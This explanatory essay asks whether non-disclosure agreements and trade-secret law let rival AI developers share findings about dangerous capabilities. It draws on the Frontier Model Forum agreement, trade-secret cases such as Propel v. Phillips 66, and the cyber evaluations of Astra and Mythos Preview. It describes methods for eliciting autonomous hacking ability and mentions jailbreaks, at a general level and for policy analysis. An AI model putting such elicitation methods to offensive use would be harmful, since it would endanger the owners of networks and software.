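# Can non-disclosure agreements let rival AI developers and governments share findings about dangerous capabilities?

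## What a warning about a dangerous capability reveals, and what a confidentiality contract promises

A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) is a contract in which the recipient of information promises the discloser not to pass it on. The recipient usually also promises to use the information only for stated purposes. Companies sign NDAs before licence talks, takeovers and joint engineering projects.

The companies that build the most capable AI models have a newer use for such promises. While testing a model, a developer may find that it could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a power company's network. Rivals training similar models would want to know, as would governments. But the details that would convince them could also help a rival copy the developer's methods or, if leaked, help an attacker.

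Some sharing of this kind already happens. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF), a non-profit that leading AI developers fund, signed a voluntary agreement to tell each other about "capabilities of concern", among other things. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, the FMF's brief on the agreement, defines these as capabilities that could cause large-scale harm to society, such as chemical and biological threats and offensive cyberattacks. It adds that sharing soon loses its value once participants fear a competitive disadvantage.

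A dangerous-capability finding consists of evidence that a model can do something dangerous and the details others need to judge that evidence. Nearly all the difficulty in sharing a finding comes from those details.

### Four layers of one finding

Suppose developer A is testing an unreleased model, which breaks into a simulated company network and takes full control of it without human help. One such network, "The Last Ones", was built by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). The attack there takes 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. Developer A wants to warn developer B, a competitor, and perhaps a government office. It can choose how much to tell them.

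| Layer | What A would tell B | What B could gain from it commercially |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Our unreleased model can carry out a long cyber operation on its own. | Knowledge that the thing is possible |
| Strength | It completed the attack in 7 of 10 attempts, at this cost, against these defences. | A measure of A's lead and a target to beat |
| Elicitation method | These prompts, tools and extra training brought the ability out. | A way to get more out of B's existing models |
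| Origin in training | This data and this kind of training produced the ability. | Part of a recipe for B's next model |

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released, but gave no test scores. Under OpenAI's risk framework, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a high-level goal. According to a White House official in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company had also voluntarily told the administration that it planned to delay the release.

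A statement like that reveals few secrets, but it also gives a doubter little to check. When Anthropic made similar claims about its model Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Cal Newport argued in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* that people should almost entirely discount what AI companies claim about their own models, at least at first.

A warning is more informative when it includes figures. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that Astra met the Critical threshold and scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in its training data, OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recent ones. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. A rival who reads this learns how good Astra is, but little about how OpenAI made it that good.

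A figure for strength also means little without the test conditions. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that performance rises log-linearly with the computing power a model may use while working. Each time the budget is multiplied by the same factor, the model gains about the same amount of progress, with no plateau observed. If A leaves out its budget, B might repeat the test with a tenth as much computing power, see its model fail and decide that A exaggerated. The version of the model matters too. In AISI's tests, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished a second practice network, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, traces part of the public doubt about Mythos to sceptics who had been looking at results for an earlier, weaker version.

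So B will soon ask about the elicitation method. Anthropic's staff published theirs in 2026. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how they put the model in an isolated environment with a program's source code and asked it, in effect, to find a security flaw. The model first rated the program's files from 1 to 5 by how likely they were to hold interesting bugs. Many copies of the model then worked in parallel on different files, and a final copy checked whether each reported bug was real and important. With a description like this, B can run the same procedure on its own model, and the results would be better evidence than anything A could assert. B can also sell the procedure as a bug-finding service. Anthropic evidently thought such a simple method was worth publishing, but a developer that had spent months refining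 a better one might not want to share it.

Carlini and colleagues disclosed only that these skills came from broad improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, and that they had not trained the model specifically for them. This may be the most useful information in the document for a rival's safety team, because it suggests that the rival's next model could acquire the same skills without anyone intending it. Anthropic gives up little by disclosing it, since it reveals no data or technique. The commercial value of the layers therefore does not rise evenly. A vague remark about training can be worth less to B than an exact elicitation method. A full account of training would be worth more than either, and would best explain why the ability is real and where else to expect it.

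Anthropic's researchers withheld the details of the flaws that Mythos Preview had found because over 99% were still unrepaired, and they conceded that this made some of their claims "difficult to verify". They instead published cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from the hidden documents. When Anthropic later releases a document, anyone can check that it matches the fingerprint and so existed in that form in April. Until then, the hash commits Anthropic to its claim but doesn't let anyone else judge whether the claim is true.

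Outsiders took about two months to assemble a fuller picture. By June Epoch AI had gathered about fifteen benchmarks and reports from companies with early access, and concluded that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting flaws. Its advance at finding flaws was less clear. In curl, a heavily checked piece of software, the model had found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. The added detail helped people believe the original claim, and also showed that the evidence was stronger for exploiting flaws than for finding them.

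An outside tester can also supply that detail. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on December 1 that both of these OpenAI models, with their safeguards off, had broken into AISI's hardest practice network in every completed run. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that AISI said the results supported OpenAI's "Critical" rating. That confirmation came nearly four months after OpenAI's first announcement, which might be too late for a rival about to release a similar model.

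### Arrow's paradox, and how a warning differs from a sale

The underlying problem is that a buyer cannot know what a piece of information is worth until he has it, and by then, as the economist Kenneth Arrow wrote in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962), "he has in effect acquired it without cost". The seller therefore cannot show that the information is worth the price without giving it away. Economists call this Arrow's information paradox.

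Arrow added that the paradox would disappear if the seller could keep property rights in the use of the information. He doubted that the law could fully secure those rights, because using information productively reveals at least part of it, employees take it with them when they change jobs, and it is very hard to define an item of information precisely enough to distinguish it from similar ones. Each of these doubts applies to some extent to AI developers' NDAs.

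Arrow also noticed that buyers who cannot inspect information may judge it by the average value of such information in the past. Newport's advice about AI companies does the same, and it penalises a developer whose warning is accurate. Leppälä (2013), in *Arrow's Paradox and Markets for Nonproprietary Information*, replied that a buyer can often know beforehand whether information is relevant, and is instead uncertain whether the seller can obtain it and will disclose it reliably. This fits the AI case well, because B doesn't need to see A's prompts to know that a finding about cyberattacks matters to a company training a similar model. B needs to know whether A ran a competent test and is reporting it honestly.

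A seller of information loses if the buyer uses it without paying. When A warns B about a dangerous capability, however, A's safety goal is for B to get the finding for free and use it right away to test its own model, tighten its security or postpone a release. Arrow pointed out that once information exists, spreading it freely is efficient.

The same information also serves other purposes. A prompt that reveals a hidden danger in B's model also makes that model better at paid security work. Even learning only that a capability exists has some value, as an example of Arrow's suggests. If tests show that one metal resists high heat, an inventor who then examines chemically related metals is using that discovery too. Similarly, if B hears only that A's model can run a long cyber operation, B knows where to direct its own research.

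B has its own reason for caution, because heeding a competitor's warning would slow it down. Anthropic wrote in its safety policy, as quoted by Axios, that the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others pressed on. A company that reasons this way will probably want more than A's word before it delays a product. A would therefore like to share the deeper layers on condition that B uses them only for safety. An NDA is the usual legal way to set such a condition. Later researchers have modelled the paradox formally and proposed sealed hardware that could evaluate a secret without disclosing it.

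### The clauses of a non-disclosure agreement

An NDA normally opens by defining the confidential information. A broad definition covers everything the parties exchange about a stated project, and a narrow one lists particular documents. A would want the definition to cover test records, prompts, spoken explanations and the fact that the conversation took place, because anyone who hears that A called B about an urgent cyber problem learns that the problem exists.

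Many agreements also require the discloser to mark documents "confidential" and to confirm spoken information in writing within some period, often 30 days. This suits planned meetings better than emergencies. OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra one evening and published it the next day. Engineers exchanging warnings at that speed could easily forget the paperwork, and under a strict marking clause, what they said on calls would be unprotected. A safer wording covers whatever a reasonable person would understand to be confidential.

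The permitted-use clause matters most for a warning, because it separates the uses A hopes for from those A fears. Dennemeyer's *How to craft an effective CDA* (a confidential disclosure agreement, another name for an NDA) lists a duty not to use the information beyond the defined purpose, alongside the duty to keep it confidential. The FMF's agreement lets members use what they learn to evaluate their models, but only to identify and reduce safety and security risks.

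A patent dispute shows what a recipient may do without such a limit. The textbook chapter *Confidentiality and Pre-license Negotiations* reprints the court's account. In August 2004 the chip maker STMicroelectronics spent hours showing SanDisk, a competitor in memory chips, how SanDisk's products allegedly infringed its patents, and handed over the supporting reports. By SanDisk's account, ST's executive remarked that the material would let SanDisk take ST to court. SanDisk wrote back that the two companies had to trust one another, and asked for an NDA. About five weeks later SanDisk sued for a ruling that the patents were invalid and that it had not infringed them. A lower court dismissed the suit, but an appeals court revived it in 2007. A would be similarly exposed if it gave its warning first and put an NDA in place only afterwards.

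Under every standard NDA, the recipient owes no duty over information that is public, that it already had, or that it developed independently. According to Dennemeyer, the recipient should have to prove that one of these exclusions applies. An AI developer may find that easy to prove about a rival's information. B almost certainly tests its own models for hacking skills and has dated records of many prompts and tools, some of them probably close to A's.

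The exclusions also give B a reason to refuse information. The trade secrets guide from WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, covers "contamination", in which a company's own work gets mixed up with someone else's secrets. If B reads A's elicitation method and its own researchers arrive at something similar a month later, B may have to prove in court that they developed it independently. Its lawyers might prefer that B learn only that the capability exists and how strong it is.

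A residuals clause can undo much of an NDA's protection. Morgan Lewis (2017), a law firm, describes it as a term that lets a party use in its own business any general information it retains in "unaided memory", regardless of the other restrictions. The argument for it is that engineers cannot separate what they learned from one partner from what they already knew, but Wyrick Robbins' *Nondisclosure Agreements* warns that a broad version "could undermine the entire agreement". Farrer & Co's *Remember, remember…..Residuals clauses in NDAs* reports that such terms are particularly common in the NDAs of big technology companies, so A may well find one in B's standard form.

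Morgan Lewis' *Residuals Clauses vs Feedback Licenses* (2025) sets out the usual limits on a residuals clause, which exclude written and recorded material and give the recipient no ownership of the underlying intellectual property. These limits protect an AI finding less well than a training data set, which nobody can memorise. Anthropic's elicitation method fits in a few sentences, so a researcher can remember it after one reading. How far the law should hold people liable for what they merely remember is a separate question. Murphy's *Can't Get It Out of My Head* (2023) takes NDAs between businesses as a good example of how such liability should work.

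The parties negotiate how long a non-disclosure agreement lasts. Terms of two to five years are common, often with a longer duty for trade secrets. In AI, the commercial advantage can fade sooner. AISI found that GLM-5.2 got as far through "The Last Ones" as Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released less than seven months earlier. But an unrepaired flaw in widely used software stays dangerous until someone fixes it, even if the agreement expires first.

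The recipient must return or delete what it received if asked. Dennemeyer also includes a ban on copying. But deleting files doesn't erase what B's staff remember, and if B has trained a model on A's test material, deleting the material doesn't change the model.

The remaining clause covers remedies. If B breaks its promise, A can sue for damages or ask a court for an injunction ordering B to stop. Many NDAs state in advance that a breach would cause irreparable harm, because US courts generally want to see such harm before they grant an injunction. To seek either remedy, A must first notice the breach. To get damages, A must also put a price on what B borrowed, which might be one prompting technique among the hundreds of changes in B's next model. An injunction can't recall an attack method that is already on the internet. How courts apply these clauses depends on the wording and on the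 records each side kept.

### Trade secrets

Trade secret law applies even to people who never signed a confidentiality contract. A trade secret is information that has value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. The owner does not register it, and protection lasts as long as the secrecy does. The World Trade Organization's TRIPS agreement, the EU Trade Secrets Directive and the US Defend Trade Secrets Act share this core definition, and INTA's *Trade Secrets Model Guidance* draws on all three, although WIPO notes that national laws differ in some key areas. The protection is narrower than a patent's because a competitor who makes the same discovery through its own work has done nothing wrong.

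An NDA helps preserve trade-secret protection. A company that tells a rival its methods without requiring confidentiality has hardly taken reasonable steps to protect them, and may lose that protection. If the rival first promises confidentiality, the methods can legally remain a secret even though both companies know them. The promise also gives the disclosing company a claim beyond the contract. An NDA binds only those who sign it, but under the US statute an outsider who obtains a secret can also be liable if they knew or had reason to know that it came through a breach of confidence. However, Wyrick Robbins warns that a loose residuals clause may destroy trade-secret protection, and some US courts have found that protection lost where a duty of confidence had expired.

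Elicitation methods and training details plainly can be trade secrets, but it is doubtful that the mere fact that a model is dangerous would qualify, because its value to a competitor is hard to pin down and A may intend to announce it anyway. A may have only the contract's definition of confidential information to protect the fact that the capability exists, and perhaps how strong it is.

### Leak and misuse

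B can breach its agreement with A by leaking information or by misusing it. A leak passes information to someone not entitled to it, as when an employee of B forwards A's prompts to a friend at a third company. Misuse is using the information for a purpose the agreement does not allow. For example, B's product team could use the prompts to build a better bug-finding service without sharing them outside the company.

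Leaks have a fair chance of being discovered, because a copy turns up where it should not be. They can also hurt people outside the agreement, for example if criminals get attack details before anyone has fixed the flaw. Misuse hurts A first, and A may never find out, because B's models improve every few months anyway and B can always say that its own staff had the idea.

Knowledge of failures is even harder to police. Jones Day's *Severed Knowledge* (2025) discusses such knowledge, which lawyers call negative trade secrets, and gives the hypothetical example of Thomas Edison's list of materials that did not work reaching Joseph Swan, his rival in developing the light bulb. If A's file shows that five ways of training a model failed, B can save a great deal of money by not trying them, and the experiments B skips leave no evidence for A's lawyers to find.

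A long record without leaks is therefore weak evidence that recipients have kept to the permitted uses. Anyone judging an arrangement under which A might warn B or a government has to ask separately whether the information leaked, whether the recipient used it for its own ends, and whether the discloser could do anything about it.

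## A company that was shown a rival's secrets under contract: Propel Fuels v. Phillips 66

Propel Fuels is a small Californian company that sells renewable diesel and an ethanol-based fuel called E85. Phillips 66 is an oil company with about 13,000 employees. In 2017 Phillips 66 considered buying Propel to get into renewable fuels. It inspected Propel's business under an NDA, then dropped the purchase and entered the market on its own. A jury later found that it had used Propel's trade secrets to do so.

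### What Propel disclosed and what Phillips 66 did with it

The two companies signed the NDA on September 25, 2017. The Superior Court of California, County of Alameda's *Order re Exemplary Damages; Interest; and Case Management Issues* (2025) describes what followed. In December, Phillips 66 made a preliminary bid of $55.8 million. By March 2018, the bid was $40 million, plus $25 million for Propel's executives if the business met certain targets. Propel had by then agreed to negotiate only with Phillips 66. While examining the company, Phillips 66's staff opened Propel's data store more than 6,300 times and downloaded 2,768 records. They received financial data and information about which filling stations suited the new fuels.

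In May a strategy adviser at Phillips 66 wrote that the company was "buying a ten-year head start in renewables". A week later Nick Dombalis, the executive supervising the purchase, was turning against it. He told his supervisor on June 7 that time was Propel's enemy, that Phillips 66 didn't need Propel's brand, and that "we know much more than we did 4 months ago". On June 27 he still assured Propel that the deal needed only the chairman's approval. Phillips 66 ended the talks on Friday, August 24. The following Monday it notified California's air regulator that it planned to enter the renewable fuels market.

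The team that had examined Propel then built the competing business. One employee deleted the word "Propel" from a list of scores for filling stations. Another, Jonathan Cohen, had the job of removing Propel's data from financial models so that his colleagues could reuse them. On September 13 he sent Dombalis an email with the subject line "Here. Take it. It's yours." and a spreadsheet that still contained some of Propel's figures.

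The order describes misuse of Propel's data but no leak.

Propel sued in February 2022, asking for $1 billion, according to Argus Media's *Jury rules against P66 in trade secret case* (2024). In October 2024 the jury awarded Propel $604.9 million, representing what Phillips 66 had gained. WilmerHale's *Readily Ascertainable* (2025) notes that the jury had to decide separately on each of 88 claimed secrets. The jury also found the misuse wilful and malicious, and on the basis of that finding Judge Michael Markman added $195 million in July 2025. With interest, the final judgment of August 5, 2025 came to $833 million. It came nearly eight years after the NDA and nearly seven years after the talks ended.

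Phillips 66 appealed in November 2025, after Judge Markman refused a new trial. The note *Contingencies and Commitments* in its February 2026 annual report (Phillips 66, 2026) listed the appeal as assigned to California's First District Court of Appeal. The company denies wrongdoing and believes that neither the law nor the facts support the verdict. Interest accrues at 10% a year, or about $83 million, but the judge granted the company's request to postpone collection. Propel, which by the judge's account "nearly imploded" when the deal collapsed, had to survive for years on its own money.

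### Proving that the recipient used the information

To win a trade-secret case, a discloser must prove that it had a secret, that the recipient owed a duty to protect it or limit its use, and that the recipient broke that duty. To recover money, it must also show what it lost or what the recipient gained. Propel had to show that misuse was more likely than not, which is the ordinary civil standard. The judge required clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard, to find that the conduct was wilful and malicious.

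The NDA mainly helped Propel show that Phillips 66 had a duty to keep the information secret or limit its use. Propel didn't sue for breach of the NDA, and Judge Markman treated it as one of several pieces of evidence of that duty. This mattered a great deal, because section 7 of the NDA ruled out lost profits and exemplary damages (sums meant to punish). Phillips 66 relied on that section, but the judge replied that it appeared to cover only breaches of the NDA, and that California law in any case voids contract terms that limit damages for wilful injury.

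A developer sharing a warning might be in a weaker position than Propel. If developer A tells developer B only that a dangerous capability exists, A may have no claim except under the contract, and a clause like section 7 could leave it with very little remedy. A should therefore read the remedies clause as closely as the permitted-use clause.

A discloser also has to state what its secret is. In California, it must do this "with reasonable particularity" before it can demand the other side's documents about the secret. A would have to describe its elicitation method before it could find out whether B had used it. Judges can restrict who sees the description, but A would still have to disclose more to enforce an earlier promise. *Readily Ascertainable* (Iott, Khan and colleagues, 2026) lists this requirement among the issues courts were still deciding in late 2025.

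A company can also lose a verdict it has won if the judge put the burden of proof on the wrong party. Law360's *9th Circ. Erases Comet's $40M Trade Secret Verdict* reports that an appeals court ordered a new trial because the trial judge had wrongly required the defendant, XP Power, to prove that the claimed secrets could have been lawfully discovered or reverse-engineered. An NDA can require the recipient to prove that one of the contract's exclusions applies, as Dennemeyer advises, but A can't count on the recipient having that burden in a trade-secret claim.

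Recipients accused of misuse usually say that their own people had the idea. The discloser has to answer with circumstantial evidence, and Propel had plenty. It could show how often Phillips 66 had opened Propel's files and how quickly the company had acted once the talks ended. It also compared the executive summary for the purchase, dated August 21, with the one for Phillips 66's own project three weeks later. The two didn't match in every field, but the judge found the comparison persuasive. He didn't believe the other reasons Phillips 66 gave for walking away, which included the cost of digging up filling stations to install new tanks and the conduct of Propel's chief executive.

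Phillips 66 could have defended itself much better by giving the competing project to a clean team, a group that had never seen Propel's secrets. Its executives knew about the practice and chose not to pay for it. Judge Markman wrote that the company should have returned, destroyed or locked away everything confidential that Propel had sent, without first determining which items were legally trade secrets.

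A clean team seems harder to use for a safety warning. B could let three of its safety researchers read A's file and bar them from product work. But B wants the warning so that it can test and fix its own model, and those three may be the people best able to do that. If they could tell their colleagues only to delay the release, the engineers wouldn't know what to repair, while a full explanation would end the separation. Dated records of its own earlier methods would still help an honest B defend itself.

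### What a court can award

An injunction could be the most alarming remedy for an AI company, since a court might in principle stop it from selling a model built with the secret. But the order has to come while the model is still in use, and developers replace models much faster than Propel's case went through the courts.

Compensation for actual loss covers what the misuse cost the discloser. Propel lost a $40 million sale and had trouble with other potential partners, who wondered why the deal had fallen through. It never tried to calculate its total loss, because a claim for unjust enrichment, which takes away the recipient's gain, was worth far more. The jury awarded about fifteen times the bid. A would probably also claim unjust enrichment, because if B copies a prompting technique, A still has the technique and loses only sales that B might have won anyway.

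B's gain would also be hard to measure. Much of it would come from experiments B didn't have to run, and US appeals courts disagree about whether a plaintiff can recover avoided costs as unjust enrichment. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the Fifth Circuit accepted such a claim in 2025, contrary to the Second Circuit's approach. The firm also reports a ruling on "head starts", the period for which a recipient must pay because it got to market early. Under that ruling, the period depends on when the recipient could have reverse-engineered the secret, even if it did so later. If outsiders could rediscover A's method by experimenting with a public model for two months, B's lawyers would argue that the head start lasted two months at most.

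California law also allows exemplary damages of up to twice the other award when the misuse is wilful and malicious. Judge Markman could have added about $1.2 billion, but he set them at three times the $65 million value of the failed deal, including the executives' incentives. He expected the total to be more than enough to make public companies treat smaller partners' secrets properly. These remedies apply between private companies, and a developer suing the US government would face different rules.

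### When the discloser's own lapses decide the case

Convolve, a company owned by the engineer Neil Singer, had a method for making computer disk drives both fast and quiet. In 1998 it signed NDAs with the computer maker Compaq and the drive maker Seagate. According to the Federal Circuit's decision in *Convolve v. Compaq* (2013), the Seagate agreement protected spoken information only if Convolve called it confidential at the time and confirmed this in writing within 20 days. The parties recorded their first meeting, in October 1998, as confidential. Convolve gave two more presentations in early 1999 and then sent Seagate slides and a letter, but it never confirmed in writing that the presentations were confidential.

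No deal followed, and Convolve sued in July 2000. Thirteen years later the appeals court upheld the rejection of 11 of the 15 trade secrets still in dispute. Filewrapper's *New and Useful* (2013) counts seven that failed because Convolve hadn't sent the written follow-up, and six that failed because they were already generally known or Seagate hadn't used them. Two failed on both grounds. One of these, a modelling technique, had already appeared in a 1993 dissertation.

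Convolve argued that everyone involved had understood the exchanges to be confidential. The court enforced the agreement as written, and Convolve's contract claim failed because the paperwork was missing. The court also ruled, as the National Law Review explains, that the information from the later meetings had lost any trade-secret status it might have had. An AI developer that gives an urgent warning by phone, without the required paperwork, could lose both its contract claim and its trade-secret protection.

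nClosures designed metal cases for tablet computers and shared its designs with Block, a manufacturer, under a confidentiality agreement. In *nClosures Inc. v. Block & Co., Inc* (2014), the Seventh Circuit refused to enforce the agreement because nClosures hadn't taken reasonable steps to keep the designs secret. According to JD Supra's *When Is Confidential Really Confidential?*, the drawings weren't marked confidential, and nClosures kept them neither under lock and key nor on a computer with limited access. If A sued B, B's lawyers would surely ask how many of A's employees could open the file of prompts, and whether A had shown it to contractors who hadn't signed a confidentiality agreement.

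Both companies could have avoided these defeats with better office routines. But those routines would not have helped with the Convolve secrets that Seagate never used, and they don't help a discloser who can't find out whether the recipient used the secrets.

### xAI's failed suit against OpenAI

A dispute between two AI developers shows how early a case can fail for lack of such evidence. Elon Musk's company xAI sued OpenAI in September 2025, alleging that former employees had taken source code and other confidential information to OpenAI. OpenAI had not received the information under an NDA between the two firms.

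Judge Rita Lin dismissed xAI's trade secret suit against OpenAI in February 2026. According to North Carolina Lawyers Weekly (2026), she wrote that xAI had alleged no facts indicating that OpenAI induced the thefts or that the employees used stolen secrets once they worked at OpenAI. Two of them had allegedly taken source code while in contact with an OpenAI recruiter, according to Engadget's *xAI's trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI has been dismissed*, but xAI didn't say whether the recruiter had told them to. xAI then asked for a six-month pause to investigate. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the judge refused because the company should have investigated before it sued.

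On June 15 she dismissed an amended version of the lawsuit for good. By then the argument centred on one engineer, Xuechen Li. Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that she found xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to reveal confidential information about xAI's chatbot, Grok, or that OpenAI's engineers knew he might have done so. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026), she held that asking a new employee to talk about past work does not amount to encouraging theft.

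The ruling means that xAI couldn't describe enough evidence to continue, which leaves open whether OpenAI used anything of xAI's. A plaintiff generally gets the other side's internal emails only after its complaint has survived this stage, and those emails may contain the only evidence. Propel got that far partly because Phillips 66 had announced a competing business to a regulator on the next working day.

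An NDA between the firms would have removed one of xAI's problems, because if A gives B a file under an NDA, A doesn't need to prove that B induced anyone to steal it or knew where it came from. A would still need some sign that B had used the file. A fuel company can't hide that it has started selling renewable diesel, but an AI developer's improved model wouldn't stand out, because everyone expects developers to improve their models.

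### When the threat of a lawsuit deters misuse

Suppose B cares only about money. It will respect the permitted-use clause if the expected cost of a judgment is larger than the gain from misuse:

*p* × *J* / (1 + *r*)^*T* > *G*

Here *p* is the chance that A detects and proves the misuse, *J* is the judgment, *T* is the number of years until B pays, *r* is the yearly rate at which B discounts future money, and *G* is B's gain, valued at the time of the misuse.

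If a court only takes away the gain, *J* equals *G*, and misuse costs B nothing on average even when it is certain to be caught. Any delay in the judgment or doubt that A will win makes misuse profitable, which is the economic case for exemplary damages. In Propel's case the whole judgment, including interest, was about 1.38 times the gain the jury found. At that ratio, a $100 million gain would lead to a $138 million judgment. That judgment would be worth only about $80 million at the start, discounted over seven years at 8%, so B would come out ahead even if A were sure to win. This overstates B's advantage somewhat, because Phillips 66's gains also arrived over several years. Still, it gives some reason to doubt Judge Markman's confidence that the sum would change how large companies behave.

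The next table uses invented numbers and assumes harsher courts, which award the legal maximum of three times the gain they can trace. The first case resembles Propel's. In the second, B uses A's elicitation method to train its next model and gains a three-month lead worth $100 million a month.

| | Files reused after failed merger talks | Method copied into a training run |
|---|---|---|
| Gain to B | $100 million | $300 million |
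| Chance that A detects and proves it | 60% | 5% |
| Judgment | $300 million | $300 million |
| Delay and discount rate | 7 years at 8% | 7 years at 20% |
| Judgment's value to B at the start | $175 million | $84 million |
| Expected cost to B | $105 million | $4 million |

In the merger case, the threat of a judgment is just about enough to deter misuse. In the training case, B expects to pay about 1.5 cents for each dollar it gains, and the judgment would have to exceed $21 billion to deter it.

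The chance of proof makes the most difference. B's researchers can run new experiments and produce clean records of them, so there need not be a spreadsheet containing A's figures. The judgment is also smaller relative to the gain, because the example assumes that the court can trace only a third of B's lead to A's method. The higher discount rate reflects how a fast-growing company might value money now against money in seven years. If its managers expect AI to transform the economy before then, they may hardly think about the judgment. The gain could also be larger than in the example if a three-month lead wins customers who then stay.

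Even at 50%, the expected cost would be only $42 million. The true figure may well be above 5%, because engineers leave traces in chat messages and code, and a disgruntled employee might report the copying. A company that wins at trial may also face an appeal. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit refused to reconsider a ruling for the aircraft start-up Zunum Aero against Boeing, as McDermott (2026) reports in *Ninth Circuit Rejects Boeing's Bid to Rehear Appeal of Trade Secret Loss*. The same year, an appeals court overturned Insulet's win in a case about wearable insulin pumps, according to Law360's *The Biggest Trade Secret Rulings Of 2026* (2026).

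Apart from the risk of a lawsuit, B may keep its promise because it wants A's next warning. A can stop sharing on suspicion alone, without convincing a jury, and other developers may hear of it and stop too. If A has a 20% chance of suspecting the copying in the example, B will choose not to copy when its future dealings with A and the others are worth more than about $1.5 billion. That figure isn't absurd for a company that might one day release a catastrophic model because it wasn't warned.

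Phillips 66 had little of this to lose. Dombalis regarded Propel as a failing business with few alternatives, and nothing suggests that he expected to need it again. It was Propel that other potential partners treated warily afterwards. Misuse also harms a company's reputation only if somebody notices it, so reputation is the weakest deterrent against the misuse that courts are worst at catching. And if A punished B by no longer sharing, B would miss warnings that A may want it to have for everyone's safety. Repeated dealing should still matter more among the few companies that build the most capable models, because they can expect to need one another's warnings for years.

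## The Frontier Model Forum's sharing agreement among rivals

The Frontier Model Forum's (FMF) March 2025 agreement gives a few competing developers a standing way to warn one another. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* reported that all member firms had signed. The members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Warnings sent this way do not reach Elon Musk's SpaceXAI or any Chinese developer.

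The agreement governs what recipients may do with information a member shares, but doesn't require any member to share. The FMF spent about a year with its members' experts and lawyers working out what they could share and which legal protections they needed. It had already alerted researchers at the other firms when Anthropic published several jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) and when OpenAI published reports on attackers, which was easier because the material was public.

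The agreement covers three kinds of information. The first is weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks or poisoned training data. The second is threats, meaning people who try to break into or manipulate models and the methods they use. The third is capabilities of concern, which include a model's ability to act on its own as well as capabilities related to weapons and hacking. Developer A's finding that its unreleased model can take over a company network belongs in the third category. If A's prompts also defeat the model's safeguards, they belong in the first.

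### Nine permitted uses, tried on one cyber finding

In May 2026, more than a year after the signing, the Frontier Model Forum published the nine ways recipients may use what they learn. Any other use is prohibited. The right-hand column shows how the nine apply when A tells developer B about its cyber finding.

| Permitted use | What B might do with A's finding |
|---|---|
| Threat detection and security | Look for attackers who already work this way |
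| Safe development of models | Train its own model to refuse such operations |
| Incident response | Plan for the day its model attacks a real network |
| Model evaluations | Repeat A's test on its own model |
| Safeguards | Block prompts like A's |
| Safety research | Study why the ability appears |
| Safety guidance | Change its internal rules on releasing models |
| Monitoring and detection | Watch for similar behaviour among its users |
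| Vulnerability assessments | Find and repair flaws in its own systems |

Six of the nine descriptions contain an explicit limit, such as "for safety and security purposes only". The wording for model development, research and guidance is looser. Safety research, for instance, may "enable independent capability and safety evaluations", and product teams also want capability evaluations.

How well these limits work depends on which layer of the finding B receives. If A discloses only that the capability exists, an engineer at B can legitimately add long cyber operations to the next round of safety tests. But the same engineer may also attend the meeting where B plans its next model, and could use the knowledge there without copying any document.

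Sharing the strength of the capability raises a different problem, because the executives who need this information for safety decisions also make commercial ones. B needs A's success rate and computing budget to run a fair comparison, and B's executives need them to decide whether to delay a release. The permitted uses seem to allow this, since they include informing "internal policies" and "governance frameworks". But the same executives also decide how fast to train the next model, and they now know how far ahead A is. Access controls can't keep that knowledge out of the commercial decision without also withholding it from the safety decision.

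The elicitation method is easier to restrict. B can keep A's prompts and tools in a repository that only its evaluation staff may open, and log each time they do. Clearly, B may run them on its own model before release but may not sell customers a bug-finding service built on them.

A case between those two matters a great deal to these companies, because Microsoft, Google and Amazon own enormous amounts of software. If Microsoft ran A's bug-finding procedure on Windows and repaired what it found, it could call that a vulnerability assessment of its "own systems". It would also be improving a product it sells, to A's disadvantage. The FMF's published summary doesn't settle whether software that a member sells to others counts as its own system. The public would be better off if such software counted, but A might then be less willing to share.

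A is least likely to share what in its training produced the ability, and the agreement doesn't oblige it to. B could use this information for safety research, for example by checking whether its own planned training data contains the same material. But B could also use it to train the ability into its own model deliberately.

The line is hardest to draw for synthetic data, training material that a model writes. The FMF's description of safe model development allows members to generate synthetic data "for fine-tuning to address known safety gaps". Suppose B takes fifty of A's prompts and has a model write ten thousand variations, each with a record of the attack that follows. B could then pair every harmful request with a refusal and train its model on the pairs, which is the use the clause is meant to allow.

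However, a model trained only on refusals would also turn away a hospital's security staff who wanted to test their own network, so B adds legitimate requests with good answers. A sensible safety team would do the same, but this training also makes the model better at security work that customers pay for. B could go further and train on the successful attacks themselves, perhaps explaining that it needed a strong attacker for internal tests. All of these training sets start from the same file, and the finished model doesn't show which one B used.

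The words "known safety gaps" do give A some basis for checking B's compliance, because B ought to be able to name the gap. B could write it down before generating any data, then measure its model's hacking skill just before and just after the fine-tuning. Better refusals with no change in skill would be good evidence of honest use, while a jump in skill would call for an explanation. Nothing the FMF has published suggests that members must keep such records.

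### What the members have shared

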